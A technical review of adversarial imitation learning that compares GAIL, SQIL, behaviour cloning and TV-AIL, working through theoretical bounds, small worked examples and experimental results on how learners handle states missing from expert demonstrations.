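For a deterministic expert, Ciosek proved that this works if there is enough data. The proof begins with what the expert itself would earn. If the demonstrations cover all but a fraction κ of the expert's long-run behaviour, the expert would average at least 1 − κ per step, so the best policy for this reward does at least as well. That policy spends nearly all its time on demonstrated pairs, where it does exactly what the expert does. Long stretches of agreement bring it into the expert's usual pattern of states. Its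 true reward per step, whatever the true reward is, is then at least

$$(1-\kappa)\,R^{E} - 4\tau\kappa$$

where $R^{E}$ is the expert's average reward per step, and τ is the expert's mixing time, roughly the number of steps it needs to settle into its usual pattern from any starting state.

The guarantee has little to do with off-course states, because it assumes that the expert's policy can get from any state to any other. Any state missing from the data is therefore one the expert would eventually visit. The guarantee allows the learner to behave badly in those states as long as it rarely reaches them. The data requirement is also very conservative. With 100 states, a mixing time of 5 and a permitted error of 0.1, the theorem requires a billion recorded steps.

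In practice the method needs far less. In continuous tasks the agent almost never repeats a demonstrated state-action pair exactly, so Ciosek used 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest demonstrated pair as the reward. This approach was competitive with GAIL on four simulated robots, including a version of Hopper. Training for 500,000 steps on Hopper took 99 minutes, compared with 214 for GAIL, which also has to train its discriminator.

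A fixed reward fails when the expert randomises. If the expert turns left half the time and right half the time, both actions earn 1, and a learner that always turns left earns the maximum reward. GAIL's changing reward corrects this. If the learner turns left 90% of the time, the formula above gives left a reward of 0.44 and right a reward of 1.79, so the learner shifts towards turning right. The adversarial part of AIL adds this correction to plain practice with a return incentive.

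SQIL lies between the two methods. It stores the demonstrations with a reward of 1 and all the learner's experience with a reward of 0, even when the learner has done what the expert did. It learns from equal numbers of samples from each. Ciosek points out that the average reward for a state-action pair is therefore the expert's frequency for that pair divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's frequencies. This is the same ratio as GAIL's optimal discriminator, except that it uses the learner's stored experience instead of its current behaviour. SQIL obtains this ratio without training a discriminator.

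To test where the benefit comes from, Reddy and colleagues removed parts of SQIL one at a time in a lunar landing game, starting the learner in a position that the demonstrations never visit. The learner practised from that position, so the test does not measure how it handles positions it first meets after training.

| Method | Success from the usual start | Success from the new start |
|---|---|---|
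| SQIL | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GAIL | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| SQIL, practice data from random actions | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| SQIL, discount set to zero | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| SQIL, no practice data | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| BC | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The most informative version sets the discount to zero, so the learner ignores later states and chooses whichever action looks most like the expert's and least like its own past behaviour. This did better than BC, so a local score has some use at unseen states, but most of the improvement appeared only when the learner also counted the value of later states. Practice with random actions was also much less useful than practice with the policy being trained, presumably because random actions seldom lead to the states that the policy reaches.

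### Three sources of generalisation

An adversarially trained policy may behave well in a state that the demonstrations lack because it practised there during training, because the discriminator interpolated the reward, or because the policy network interpolated the action. Each of these can fail separately.

Practice only helps in states that the learner reached often enough during training, and from which it went on to behave correctly. The discriminator only has to recognise demonstrated states correctly for this to work. The lunar landing results suggest that practice matters a great deal.

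A neural-network discriminator gives similar scores to similar state-action pairs, so an undemonstrated state close to the data can have a useful reward of its own. Ciosek's distance-based reward does this explicitly. At a state near a demonstrated one, the action with the highest immediate reward is close to the demonstrated action, much as in BC.

*KlaskTron-IL* tests this interpolation directly in a table-top game. The experiment took recorded expert situations, changed only the distance between the player's peg and the ball, and scored the altered versions with the discriminator. The score fell steadily as the distance grew. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, and it applied this to positions that were not in the recordings.

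In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. Discriminators given only states worked almost as well as those also given actions. This fits the argument above, since a learner can get most of the training signal it needs from scores for the states its actions lead to.

How finely the discriminator can distinguish states also affects what the learner imitates. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe a corridor with three rows, in which the true goal is to stay out of the bottom row. The expert always keeps to the middle. Suppose the learner has a fault that sometimes moves it down one row at the second step, after which it can't recover. BC copies the expert and stays in the middle at the first step, so the fault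 puts it in the bottom row. A learner that practises can discover that if it moves up first, the fault only returns it to the middle, although the expert never moves up. To discover this, it needs a reward that treats the top and middle rows alike. A discriminator that could tell them apart perfectly would mark the top row as non-expert and discourage the safer choice. Some coarseness in the discriminator therefore helps, provided the differences it ignores don't matter to the true goal.

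A discriminator trained on few demonstrations may memorise them. It then behaves like the table described earlier and scores even good expert behaviour as non-expert if it is not in the data. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this kind of overfitting is one reason replaying expert data to the learner hardly helped.

The policy network also interpolates, as it does in BC. After training, this is usually the only one of the three that still operates, because the learner no longer practises and the discriminator is no longer used. (Some methods keep the learned reward and plan with it in a new environment, which a later section covers.) An adversarially trained network has an advantage over a cloned one because it has been trained on many states around the expert's path as well as those along it. But beyond those states, it extrapolates with no more guidance than a cloned network.

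### States that nobody visits, or that the learner leaves behind

At a state that neither the expert nor the learner ever visits, the optimal discriminator is undefined, because its formula gives zero divided by zero. A neural discriminator still outputs some number there, but the learner never receives that number as a reward, so it cannot be used to correct the policy. The policy's action at that state comes entirely from interpolation.

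The benefit of adversarial training is less clear in states that the learner visits early and later abandons. An untrained Hopper constantly leans and falls, but it leans less as it improves. In the original GAIL, each round uses only fresh episodes, so leaning states eventually drop out of the training data for both the policy and the discriminator. Later updates for other states can then overwrite what the policy learned about leaning. What it learned early may also be poor, because it reflects what was worth doing when the policy was still bad at everything else. For example, a trained Hopper might be able to recover from a lean in a way that an untrained one could not.

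Kostrikov and colleagues changed this by keeping old experience in a replay buffer. The discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far, and the learner keeps training on old transitions, with rewards recalculated from the latest discriminator. They did this to reduce interaction with the environment, which fell by a factor of about ten on average, but the buffer should also help the policy retain its recovery skills. Orsini and colleagues found that never deleting anything from the buffer worked best in most of their environments. Neither group directly tested recovery from states the policy had stopped visiting, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

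### How the loop fails

All this assumes that the learner finds the demonstrated states. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL explores randomly to find which actions bring it closer to the expert, whereas DAgger can query the expert. Swamy and colleagues proved that when a method repeatedly solves a reinforcement learning problem under an adversarial reward, the number of interactions it needs grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a branching tree in which the expert always turns left. If only the expert's final node has a reward, a learner facing 20 turns may have to search about a million endings.

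This example is harder than most practical cases because it assumes that reward appears only at the end. A discriminator that also scores the expert's earlier turns highly would give reward along the whole route. The difficulty is more serious for a learner that starts far from any demonstrated state. Random actions will soon return it to the path from two steps away, but from twenty steps away they may never do so, and its estimate of the value of returning then stays at zero because it has no evidence that it can return.

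Swamy and colleagues start practice episodes at states taken from the demonstrations. This removes the exponential search, but in the worst case the loss again grows with the square of the horizon, as in BC. A learner that always starts from the expert's states gets less experience of the states its own earlier mistakes would lead to, so their practical algorithm mixes these starts with ordinary ones. The algorithm also needs a simulator that can be set to any chosen state, whereas AIL normally assumes only reward-free interaction.

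Exploration can also stop too soon. *Learning from Guided Play* (2023) reports that in robot manipulation tasks such as stacking blocks, a learner can settle on behaviour that matches part of the expert's data but avoids states crucial to the task. Its method adds practice on simpler tasks, such as reaching, to bring the learner into those states.

Adversarial training also fails when the discriminator separates the learner's data from the expert's too easily. If the learner's behaviour barely overlaps with the expert's, D is close to 0 for everything the learner does, and slightly better attempts get no more reward than hopeless ones. This is more likely with images, because they contain many details that might distinguish the two. In a car racing game played from images, with ordinary starting positions, Reddy and colleagues recorded an average score of 698 for BC and −66 for GAIL, about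 the same as random driving. SQIL scored 704 with the same underlying reinforcement learning algorithm as GAIL, so GAIL's learned reward probably caused its low score.

An overconfident discriminator can also err in the other direction, giving scores near 1 to poor behaviour early in training, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe. The reward −log(1 − D) is 0.69 at D = 0.5 but 9.2 at D = 0.9999, so a few such errors can dominate an update. One proposed fix is to cap the reward, but Orsini and colleagues found that this helped only slightly with −log(1 − D). They found that slowing the discriminator down helped more, and its best learning rate could be several hundred times lower than the policy's. On the harder tasks, limiting how sharply its output could change also helped. But a discriminator can learn too slowly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement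 Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial training to written reasoning, updates the discriminator several times per policy step because a single update left the reward noisy and open to exploitation.

Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to avoid the difficult early phase. Orsini and colleagues tried this and found that the policy usually deteriorated quickly, because its first updates came from an untrained discriminator and untrained value estimates. The final gain was very small in most environments.

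The signal also weakens as training succeeds. If the learner matches the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for every pair it visits, and every pair has a reward of 0.69. If the learner visits a pair 10% too often, the reward for that pair is 0.65, a difference that noise can easily hide. A replay buffer partly offsets this. If half of the buffer is old failures in states the expert never visits, and the other half matches the expert, D is 0.67 for the expert's pairs and 0 for the failures.

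However, the reward can also be flat when the learner fails. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the scores in the peg-and-ball test ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, as they might near a perfect match, yet the learner played badly and mostly hovered around the centre. Its movement commands were almost always five times larger than any the expert could give, so the two should have been very easy to tell apart, but the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%. One safeguard froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data passed 75%. This may have kept it from using the difference, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

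## When matching recovers the expert's action at an undemonstrated state

In adversarial imitation learning (AIL), the learner is trained to return to demonstrated states, even where the expert would do something else. In some tasks, however, only the expert's action leads back. Xu and colleagues studied such tasks in a 2022 paper and proved that a form of AIL then takes the expert's action even in undemonstrated states. The paper, which reworks part of the earlier *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond* (2021), is the most direct theoretical treatment of such states.

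### Tasks in which every mistake is final

The setting is tabular, and the learner may follow a different rule at each step of the episode. The method, TV-AIL, takes its name from the total variation distance. It adds up the absolute differences between the learner's distribution and the estimate of the expert's:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{(s,a)} \left| d_h^{\pi}(s,a) - \hat{d}_h^{E}(s,a) \right|$$

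Here $\hat{d}_h^{E}(s,a)$ is the share of demonstrations that contain the pair (s, a) at step h. At each step the inner sum lies between 0, for a perfect match, and 2, for no overlap. The usual definition of total variation distance halves this sum, which does not change the best policy. The learner knows the transition rule, so it can compute its own distribution exactly.

The tasks have good states and bad states, with the following rules:

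- In a good state, one action is the expert's and earns one point. Every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state.
- The expert's action always leads to a good state, and every good state has some chance of coming next.
- Bad states earn nothing, and no action leads out of them.

For this class of tasks, Xu and colleagues had in mind robots like Hopper and Atari games such as Pong and Breakout. The class also includes Rajaraman and colleagues' hard problem for behaviour cloning (BC), so BC's gap on tasks in this class can grow with the square of the horizon.

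### Two demonstrations and an unseen start

The smallest interesting case has two good states, one bad state, two actions and two steps. An episode starts in either good state with equal probability. The expert's action leads to either good state with equal probability, and the other action leads to the bad state. The expert earns two points per episode.

Suppose there are two demonstrations, both starting in the first good state. At step two, one is still in that state and the other has moved to the second good state. The second good state is therefore undemonstrated at step one.

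BC copies the expert's action everywhere else and guesses in that one case. Half of all episodes start in the second state, and half of the guesses are wrong, so BC errs in a quarter of episodes. Each error loses both points, so the imitation gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

One of the demonstrations shows the expert's action in the second state, but at step two. BC cannot use it because the setting allows the expert to act differently at different steps. A BC learner that assumed the expert follows the same rule at both steps would have no gap in this example.

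For TV-AIL, let β be the probability that the learner takes the expert's action in the second state at step one, and suppose it copies the expert everywhere else. At step one, the learner is in each good state half the time, but all the demonstrations are in the first. The mismatch is 0.5 for the first state and 0.5β + 0.5(1 − β) = 0.5 for the second, where the two terms are for the expert's action and the other action. The total is 1 for every β, so the learner cannot identify the right action from step one alone. This is the flat score at undemonstrated states described earlier.

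At step two, the learner is in each good state with probability 0.25(1 + β) and in the bad state with probability 0.5(1 − β). The demonstrations have 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mismatch at step two is therefore

$$2\,\big|0.25(1+\beta)-0.5\big| + 0.5(1-\beta) = 1-\beta$$

and the total over both steps is 2 − β. The only minimum is at β = 1, where the learner takes the expert's action every time and has no gap.

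| Chance of the expert's action, β | Mismatch at step one | Mismatch at step two | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (a guess, as in BC) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even the expert's own policy has a total mismatch of 1, because two demonstrations badly misrepresent where episodes start. TV-AIL cannot remove this error, but the error is harmless here because the choice of action doesn't affect it. The action affects only step two, where a mistake puts the learner in a state the expert never visits.

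### Working backwards from the end

Xu and colleagues proved that this holds for every task in the class, whatever the task's length. With at least one demonstration, any policy that exactly minimises the mismatch takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last.

The proof works backwards through the episode. Suppose the learner already takes the expert's action at all later steps before the last one, and consider its choice at step h in a good state. Let p be the probability that the learner is in this state, e the share of demonstrations in it, and x the probability of taking the expert's action. The state's contribution to the mismatch at step h is

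$$|e - p\,x| + p\,(1-x)$$

The second term appears because the demonstrations never contain any other action. Raising x reduces the total until px reaches e, after which the total stays at p − e, so taking the expert's action every time is always among the best choices. But if the state is undemonstrated, e is zero and every value of x is equally good.

The later steps break the tie. Suppose the learner makes mistakes at step h with total probability δ. At each later step, its probability of being in a bad state is then higher by δ. The demonstrations never visit bad states, so the mismatch there rises by δ. The learner's probability of being in a good state falls by the same δ, which can partly offset the rise if the learner was visiting some good states more often than the demonstrations do.

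It cannot compensate fully, however. The demonstrations' shares of the good states add up to 1, and the learner's add up to at most 1. There must then be at least one good state that the learner visits no more often than the demonstrations do. The expert's action would have led to that state with some probability, and losing those visits makes the mismatch there worse. The total therefore rises with every mistake, including mistakes in undemonstrated states. (The last step needs slightly more care, since the learner may also err there, but the conclusion is the same.)

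At the last step itself, no later step can break the tie, and the learner may choose wrongly. By then it has visited the good states exactly as often as the expert does, so it can lose only the final point. More demonstrations also improve the estimate for the last step. Together these give

$$J(\pi^{E}) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^{\mathrm{AIL}})\big] \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{|S|-1}{N}}\right)$$

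where the expectation is over the random choice of demonstrations. The horizon does not appear. With 20 states, the second term drops below 1 only after 76 demonstrations, so for small datasets the useful part of the result is the flat limit of one point.

TV-AIL improves slowly from there because of the square root. BC's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it falls below TV-AIL's only when N exceeds roughly |S|H⁴, which is 20 trillion demonstrations for 20 states and 1,000 steps. Xu and colleagues also describe two ways to fix the last step. The learner can also match the distribution of states reached after the final action, or use BC's policy for the last step alone. The second fix reduces the gap to order min(1, |S|/N), which is better than BC's bound for any number of demonstrations.

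### One demonstration and a thousand steps

Xu and colleagues tested this on a simulated task with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions. They gave BC and TV-AIL a single demonstration and varied the horizon. The maximum return equals the horizon. The last column shows the error in the estimate of the expert's distribution, summed over all steps.

| Horizon | Gap, BC | Gap, TV-AIL | Error in the estimate |
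|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.89 | 0.69 | 189.47 |
| 500 | 498.91 | 0.70 | 947.37 |
| 1,000 | 998.87 | 0.71 | 1,894.74 |
| 2,000 | 1,998.88 | 0.71 | 3,789.47 |

BC loses almost all of the reward. At each step, a single demonstration shows the right action in only one of the 19 good states. In the other 18, BC picks at random and is right half the time. Its chance of surviving a step is about 1/19 + 9/19, or 53%, and it earns about 1.1 points before it fails. Ten demonstrations hardly help, because BC's gap from the expert is still 997.60 at a horizon of 1,000, compared with 0.55 for TV-AIL.

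TV-AIL does well even though its estimate of the expert's distribution is almost as inaccurate as possible. With a single demonstration, the estimate puts all the weight at each step on one state, although the expert is equally likely to be in any of 19. The error is 36/19 per step, or about 1.89 out of a maximum of 2.

Older analyses of AIL cannot explain this result. They bound the imitation gap by the distance between the learner's distribution and the expert's, which is at most the error in the estimate of the expert's distribution plus the learner's mismatch with that estimate. Because the learner has minimised its mismatch, the mismatch is no larger than the expert's own, which is the error in the estimate. The gap is therefore at most twice that error. At 1,000 steps this bound is about 3,789 points, but the largest possible loss in the task is 1,000. The argument is correct and covers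 every tabular task, but it treats errors at different steps as unrelated, while the backward proof uses the connection between them.

Three other adversarial methods, including GAIL, also had gaps below one point that did not grow with the horizon. GAIL's gap was about 0.95, or 18/19, which is the loss of a learner that chooses wrongly in every undemonstrated state at the last step and correctly everywhere else.

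These policies are tables, so there is no neural network to generalize an action from one state to another. The learner must therefore find the correct actions in undemonstrated states from their consequences at later steps. The tabular result is useful evidence because, on a real robot, interpolation by the policy and the discriminator could produce the same improvement.

The comparison with BC is much less informative, because BC has to learn a separate rule for every step even though the simulated expert takes the same action in a good state at every step. A demonstration of 1,000 steps will almost certainly pass through all 19 good states. A BC learner that used one rule for all steps would then reproduce the expert perfectly from that demonstration, and would avoid TV-AIL's error at the last step. BC's loss in the table is so large because it learns a separate rule for each step. Sharing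 one rule across steps would remove a factor of H from its gap, as described earlier.

### When actions do not affect later states

The backward argument fails if the learner's action doesn't affect the next state. Xu and colleagues showed this with a second class of tasks, in which an episode stays in its starting state whatever the learner does. The expert's action earns one point and other actions earn nothing.

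The starting distribution now fixes how often the learner visits each state, and a mistake at one step does not affect later ones. The task splits into H separate matching problems, each of which gives as little information about undemonstrated states as the last step did before. TV-AIL can make mistakes even in states that the demonstrations contain.

Take two equally likely starting states and a single step. By chance, four of ten demonstrations start in the first state and six in the second. If the learner takes the expert's action with probability x in the first state, that state's mismatch is

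$$|0.4 - 0.5x| + 0.5(1-x)$$

This is 0.1 at x = 0.8 and stays there up to x = 1. The learner is in the first state in 50% of episodes and the demonstrations are there in only 40%, so the extra 10% counts as a mismatch whichever action the learner takes. In the second state, which the demonstrations over-represent, the only minimum is where the learner always takes the expert's action.

So a policy that takes the wrong action in the first state a fifth of the time matches the data exactly as well as the expert's policy does. Its imitation gap is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Behaviour cloning has no gap, because its training data includes the expert's action in both states.

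In a longer episode, the same 4–6 split appears at every step, because each demonstration stays where it started. The gap can then reach 0.1 points per step, or 100 points in an episode of 1,000 steps. BC is still exact. In general, the worst policy that TV-AIL could return has a gap of half the total error in the estimate. If the algorithm picks at random among the equally good policies, the gap on the hardest task in this class is of order

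$$\min\left(H,\; H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}\right)$$

which is linear in the horizon. No analysis can therefore give TV-AIL a gap independent of the horizon on every task.

Xu and colleagues also simulated this class, with 100 states and a horizon of 1,000. TV-AIL's gap was 495 with one demonstration and about 180 with a hundred, and the other adversarial methods did about as badly. The paper does not report BC's results, but they can be calculated. One demonstration leaves 99% of the starts undemonstrated, and guessing between two actions there loses 495 points. A hundred demonstrations miss about 37% of the starts, for a loss of about 183. So in these simulations TV-AIL did no better than guessing in undemonstrated states, and it was not noticeably worse than BC. TV-AIL can err in a demonstrated state only if the state's share of the demonstrations is below its true starting probability, as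 in the ten-demonstration example. That could not happen here, because each state had a starting probability of 1%, and with at most 100 demonstrations, any state that appeared made up at least 1% of them.

### Copying an accident in the data

Xu and colleagues expect tasks with such isolated states to be rare in practice, which seems right. But matching can also fail in demonstrated states, even when actions affect what comes next. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a wrong action leads to a state that the expert also visits.

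In their illustration, a drone starts either in the open or among trees, with equal probability. The expert's action takes it to either place with equal probability, and it then stays there for the rest of the episode, earning one point per step in the open and none among the trees. A wrong action among the trees keeps it there.

In 100 demonstrations of 100 steps, suppose 55 happen to end up among the trees. A learner that copied the expert would end up there only 50% of the time. It can raise this to 55% by taking the wrong action in a fifth of the episodes that start among the trees. Doing so adds at most 0.2 to the mismatch at the first step but removes 0.1 at each of the 99 later steps, so a learner that minimises the total mismatch will take the wrong action in those episodes. It loses about five points per episode, although the demonstrations showed the right action in both places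 and BC would copy it exactly.

The deviation reduces the total mismatch when at least three steps follow it. This fits Swamy and colleagues' theorem, which requires a horizon of at least four. On a task with two states and two actions, the gap is of order H/√N with a probability that does not shrink as N grows.

In the ten-demonstration example, the expert's policy was tied for best, so a different tie-breaking rule would have solved the problem. Here the wrong action matches the data strictly better than the expert's action does, so more precise optimisation would only make the learner choose it more reliably.

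The same paper also contains an example much like Xu and colleagues' good case. The expert's action leads at random to one of many states, some of which are missing from the demonstrations. In those missing states, a matching learner takes the expert's action because it can lead back to demonstrated states, while BC may take a different one. The learner needs to treat the data as a reliable record of where the expert goes in one of the paper's two examples, and as a noisy sample in the other. Training both BC and a matching learner and keeping the better one does not fully solve this, because both fail on a task that is equally likely to be either kind.

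Replay estimation, proposed by Swamy and colleagues, improves the estimate before matching begins. It trains a BC policy on part of the demonstrations and runs that policy many times in a simulator, using only the stretches where the expert's action is known with confidence. Elsewhere it uses the raw frequencies in the remaining demonstrations. In the drone example, repeated runs of the known action would bring the estimate close to 50–50, and the learner would have almost no reason to choose the wrong action. Replay makes the target more accurate, so matching can then fill in the missing actions as before, but replay does not itself reveal the expert's action in an undemonstrated state.

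### How much depends on the assumptions

For matching to recover the expert's action at an undemonstrated state, the learner must know the transition rule and optimise almost exactly. The task must also be one where the expert's action connects all the good states and mistakes are permanent. Some of these conditions are much more restrictive than others.

Rajaraman and colleagues had already pointed out that a learner that knows the transition rule can do better in states missing from the demonstrations. But Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that with three or more states, such a learner's worst-case gap still grows with the horizon H, as H^(3/2)/N. The constant limit of one point therefore depends on the particular class of tasks.

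In that class, the transition rule provides almost all the information needed to find the expert's action, because in a good state it is the only action that does not lead to a bad state. A learner could find it by never entering a state from which no demonstrated state can be reached, without a discriminator or any measure of mismatch. On Rajaraman and colleagues' hard problem for BC, where expert queries do not help, full knowledge of the transitions reduces the gap to one point at most. Much of the advantage over BC in these tasks comes from information about the environment.

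A learner on Hopper has to learn the transition rule by acting in the environment. Xu and colleagues expect similar results as long as the learner can estimate its own distribution accurately, but their theorems do not cover what it takes to reach that accuracy. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists newer bounds that do, which a later section discusses.

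In practice, a learner only gets close to the minimum total mismatch, say within ε of it. Let c be the smallest probability, over all pairs of good states, that the learned policy reaches the second state at a later step after taking the expert's action in the first. Xu and colleagues proved that the gap then increases by at most the order of ε/c. In their simulation with one demonstration, ε/c was between 0.42 and 0.44 at every horizon, so the bound on the extra loss is only a few points out of 1,000.

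That figure does not show how accurate the optimisation was. With 19 good states, c is at most 1/19, so ε was at most about 0.023. The expert's own policy has a mismatch of about 1,895 at this horizon, so the learner had come within about one part in 80,000 of the minimum. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning on noisy samples is unlikely to be as accurate.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find a good policy. If the learner still guesses in most states, its chance of remaining in good states for hundreds of steps is tiny, so c is tiny and the bound is useless. The objective can be non-convex, so a method that improves the policy in small steps could in principle get stuck. For tabular tasks with a known transition rule, Xu and colleagues give procedures that avoid this, including an exact solution by linear programming. They leave open why the gradient-based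 method in their simulation found policies with a large c.

**Full connectivity** requires every good state to have some chance of following every other one. This is unrealistic for a hopping robot, which cannot go from take-off to landing in 0.008 seconds. But some connection is necessary. Suppose that in the two-step example, the expert's action always leads from the first state back to itself, and from the second state to a third good state. Both demonstrations now stay in the first state. From the second state, the expert's action leads to the third state and the wrong action leads to the bad state. Neither appears in the demonstrations, so both actions produce the same mismatch. TV-AIL therefore cannot distinguish between them, and it can lose a full point on average, as much as if it always chose wrongly in the second state.

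The proof suggests that a weaker condition would often be enough. Matching favours the expert's action if that action can bring the learner, at some later step, to a state it would otherwise visit too rarely. A route that takes 50 steps to rejoin the demonstrations can still meet this condition if the episode lasts long enough. TV-AIL compares the learner's and expert's distributions at each step, so the learner must rejoin at the right time and in the right state. Practical versions of GAIL usually pool all the steps, which removes the timing requirement but also discards some information.

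In Xu and colleagues' main class, every action other than the expert's leads to a failure state with no way out. In practice, mistakes are often milder. Hopper can push off slightly too hard and stay upright, and the drone example shows what can happen when a wrong action leads to an acceptable state. Xu and colleagues note that their analysis extends to tasks with several safe actions, as long as the reward depends only on the state. The learner then earns the expert's return up to the last step but may take different actions.

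Because failure is permanent, BC's mistakes do a lot of harm. They are also easy for AIL to detect, since a single wrong action adds to the mismatch at every remaining step. If the learner could leave the bad state after one step, a mistake would do much less harm and give AIL a much weaker signal.

The theorem does not cover recovery, because the off-course states in this class are inescapable. Adding a way out would not by itself guarantee recovery, because a policy that minimises the mismatch exactly would still never enter an off-course state. Its action there would remain unspecified, so it might not take the exit.

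## What the choice of discrepancy measure changes

The last section used total variation to compare the learner's state-action distribution with the expert's. GAIL uses a different measure, and its successors use others. A learner that matches the expert exactly gets a perfect score on all of them, but the choice matters because in practice limited data, a limited policy class or imperfect training always prevents an exact match.

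### One mismatch, six measures

Let p(x) be how often the expert visits a state-action pair x, and q(x) how often the learner does.

- Total variation is half the sum of the differences, $\frac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$.
- The forward KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, an average over the expert's visits.
- The reverse KL divergence is $\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$, an average over the learner's visits.
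- The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2. It is half the KL divergence from p to m plus half the KL divergence from q to m, and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.
- The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. It needs a definition of distance between pairs.
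- Moment matching takes a chosen set of functions and finds the largest difference between a function's average under p and its average under q. Statisticians call this an integral probability metric.

The first four are f-divergences, which depend only on the ratio p/q at each pair.

Suppose an expert splits its time equally between two states and never visits a third. One learner strays into the third state 10% of the time and otherwise copies the expert. Another learner always stays in the first state. In the table, the first two states are a distance c apart, and the third is a distance d from each of them. The moment-matching row uses one function, equal to 1 in the expert's two states and 0 in the third.

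| Measure | Straying learner (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | Single habit (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Forward KL | 0.105 | Infinite |
| Reverse KL | Infinite | 0.69 |
| JS | 0.036 | 0.22 |
| Wasserstein | 0.10 × d | 0.50 × c |
| Moment matching | 0.10 | 0 |

Reverse KL is infinite for the straying learner because it divides by the expert's frequency in the third state, which is zero. Forward KL is infinite for the learner with a single habit, which never visits the second state. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mode-covering". They call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because minimising it tends to leave the learner with one of the expert's habits.

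*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of covering with an expert who steers left or right around a tree. The learner can either always go left or use a noisy policy that goes left and right equally often but sometimes drives straight into the tree. Forward KL ranks the noisy policy higher however often it crashes, as long as it sometimes goes each way. Reverse KL ranks always going left higher. Under total variation and JS, the two policies tie when the noisy one crashes half the time, so a learner that hits the tree in 40% of episodes ranks above one that always passes safely.

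Ke and colleagues compared every available policy on a three-action problem of this kind and on a small grid with an undesirable centre. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best policies under forward KL and JS fell between the routes. They recommend reverse KL when imitating any one of the expert's habits is good enough.

The third state could also be an undemonstrated one. Its recorded frequency would still be zero, so no f-divergence can distinguish this case from real straying. If episodes sometimes begin in an undemonstrated state, reverse KL is infinite for every policy, including the expert's own, so it cannot rank them. Total variation and JS stay finite. Wasserstein distance also depends on how close the state is to the demonstrations.

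### From a measure to a reward

In practice the learner has samples from both distributions, not the frequencies themselves. Each measure has a dual form, which replaces the formula with a search for the best function and needs only averages over samples. For an f-divergence, defined by a convex function f, it is

$$\sum_x q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_p[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_q[f^*(\varphi)], \qquad f^*(t)=\max_u\,\big(ut-f(u)\big)$$

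After some rearrangement, the individual cases are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\max_{w>0}\; 1+\mathbb{E}_p[\log w]-\mathbb{E}_q[w]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\max_{w>0}\; 1+\mathbb{E}_q[\log w]-\mathbb{E}_p[w]$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\log 2+\tfrac12\max_{0<D<1}\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)]\big\}$$

The best function is the discriminator, and the JS line contains GAIL's objective from earlier. The other three measures share a simpler form:

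$$\max_{g\in G}\; \mathbb{E}_p[g]-\mathbb{E}_q[g]$$

For total variation, G contains every function with values between 0 and 1. For Wasserstein distance, it contains every 1-Lipschitz function, meaning one that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. For moment matching, the designer chooses G.

If g in this form is a possible reward, the mismatch is the most that the learner could lose per step, compared with the expert, under any reward in G. Choosing G therefore means choosing which rewards the learner must do well on. In the example, the straying learner loses 0.10 per step under a reward of 1 in the expert's states and 0 in the third.

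For f-divergences, the reward comes from the discriminator's output D. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) show which reward corresponds to each measure. They compare GAIL with one of its successors, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), and with FAIRL, their own forward-KL variant. The table gives each reward for the straying learner under an optimal discriminator, for which D/(1 − D) = p/q.

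| Method | Measure | Reward | At the expert's states | At the third state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | JS | −log(1 − D) | 0.75 | 0 |
| AIRL | Reverse KL | log(p/q) | 0.11 | Minus infinity |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | −(p/q) log(p/q) | −0.12 | 0 |

These labels are not always consistent. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, for example, describe GAIL with AIRL's measure and reward.

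In FAIRL's row, the third state has a higher reward than the expert's states, so a learner trained on these scores would stray more. This happens even though the reward, averaged over the learner's visits, equals minus the forward KL. Differentiating forward KL gives a different reward, the ratio p/q, which is 1.11 at the expert's states and 0 at the third. Ghasemipour and colleagues also observe that FAIRL's reward severely penalises states that the expert visits more than the learner does. They interpret this as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards, but in this small example the learner would never return to the expert's states.

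### Is it the measure or the state visits?

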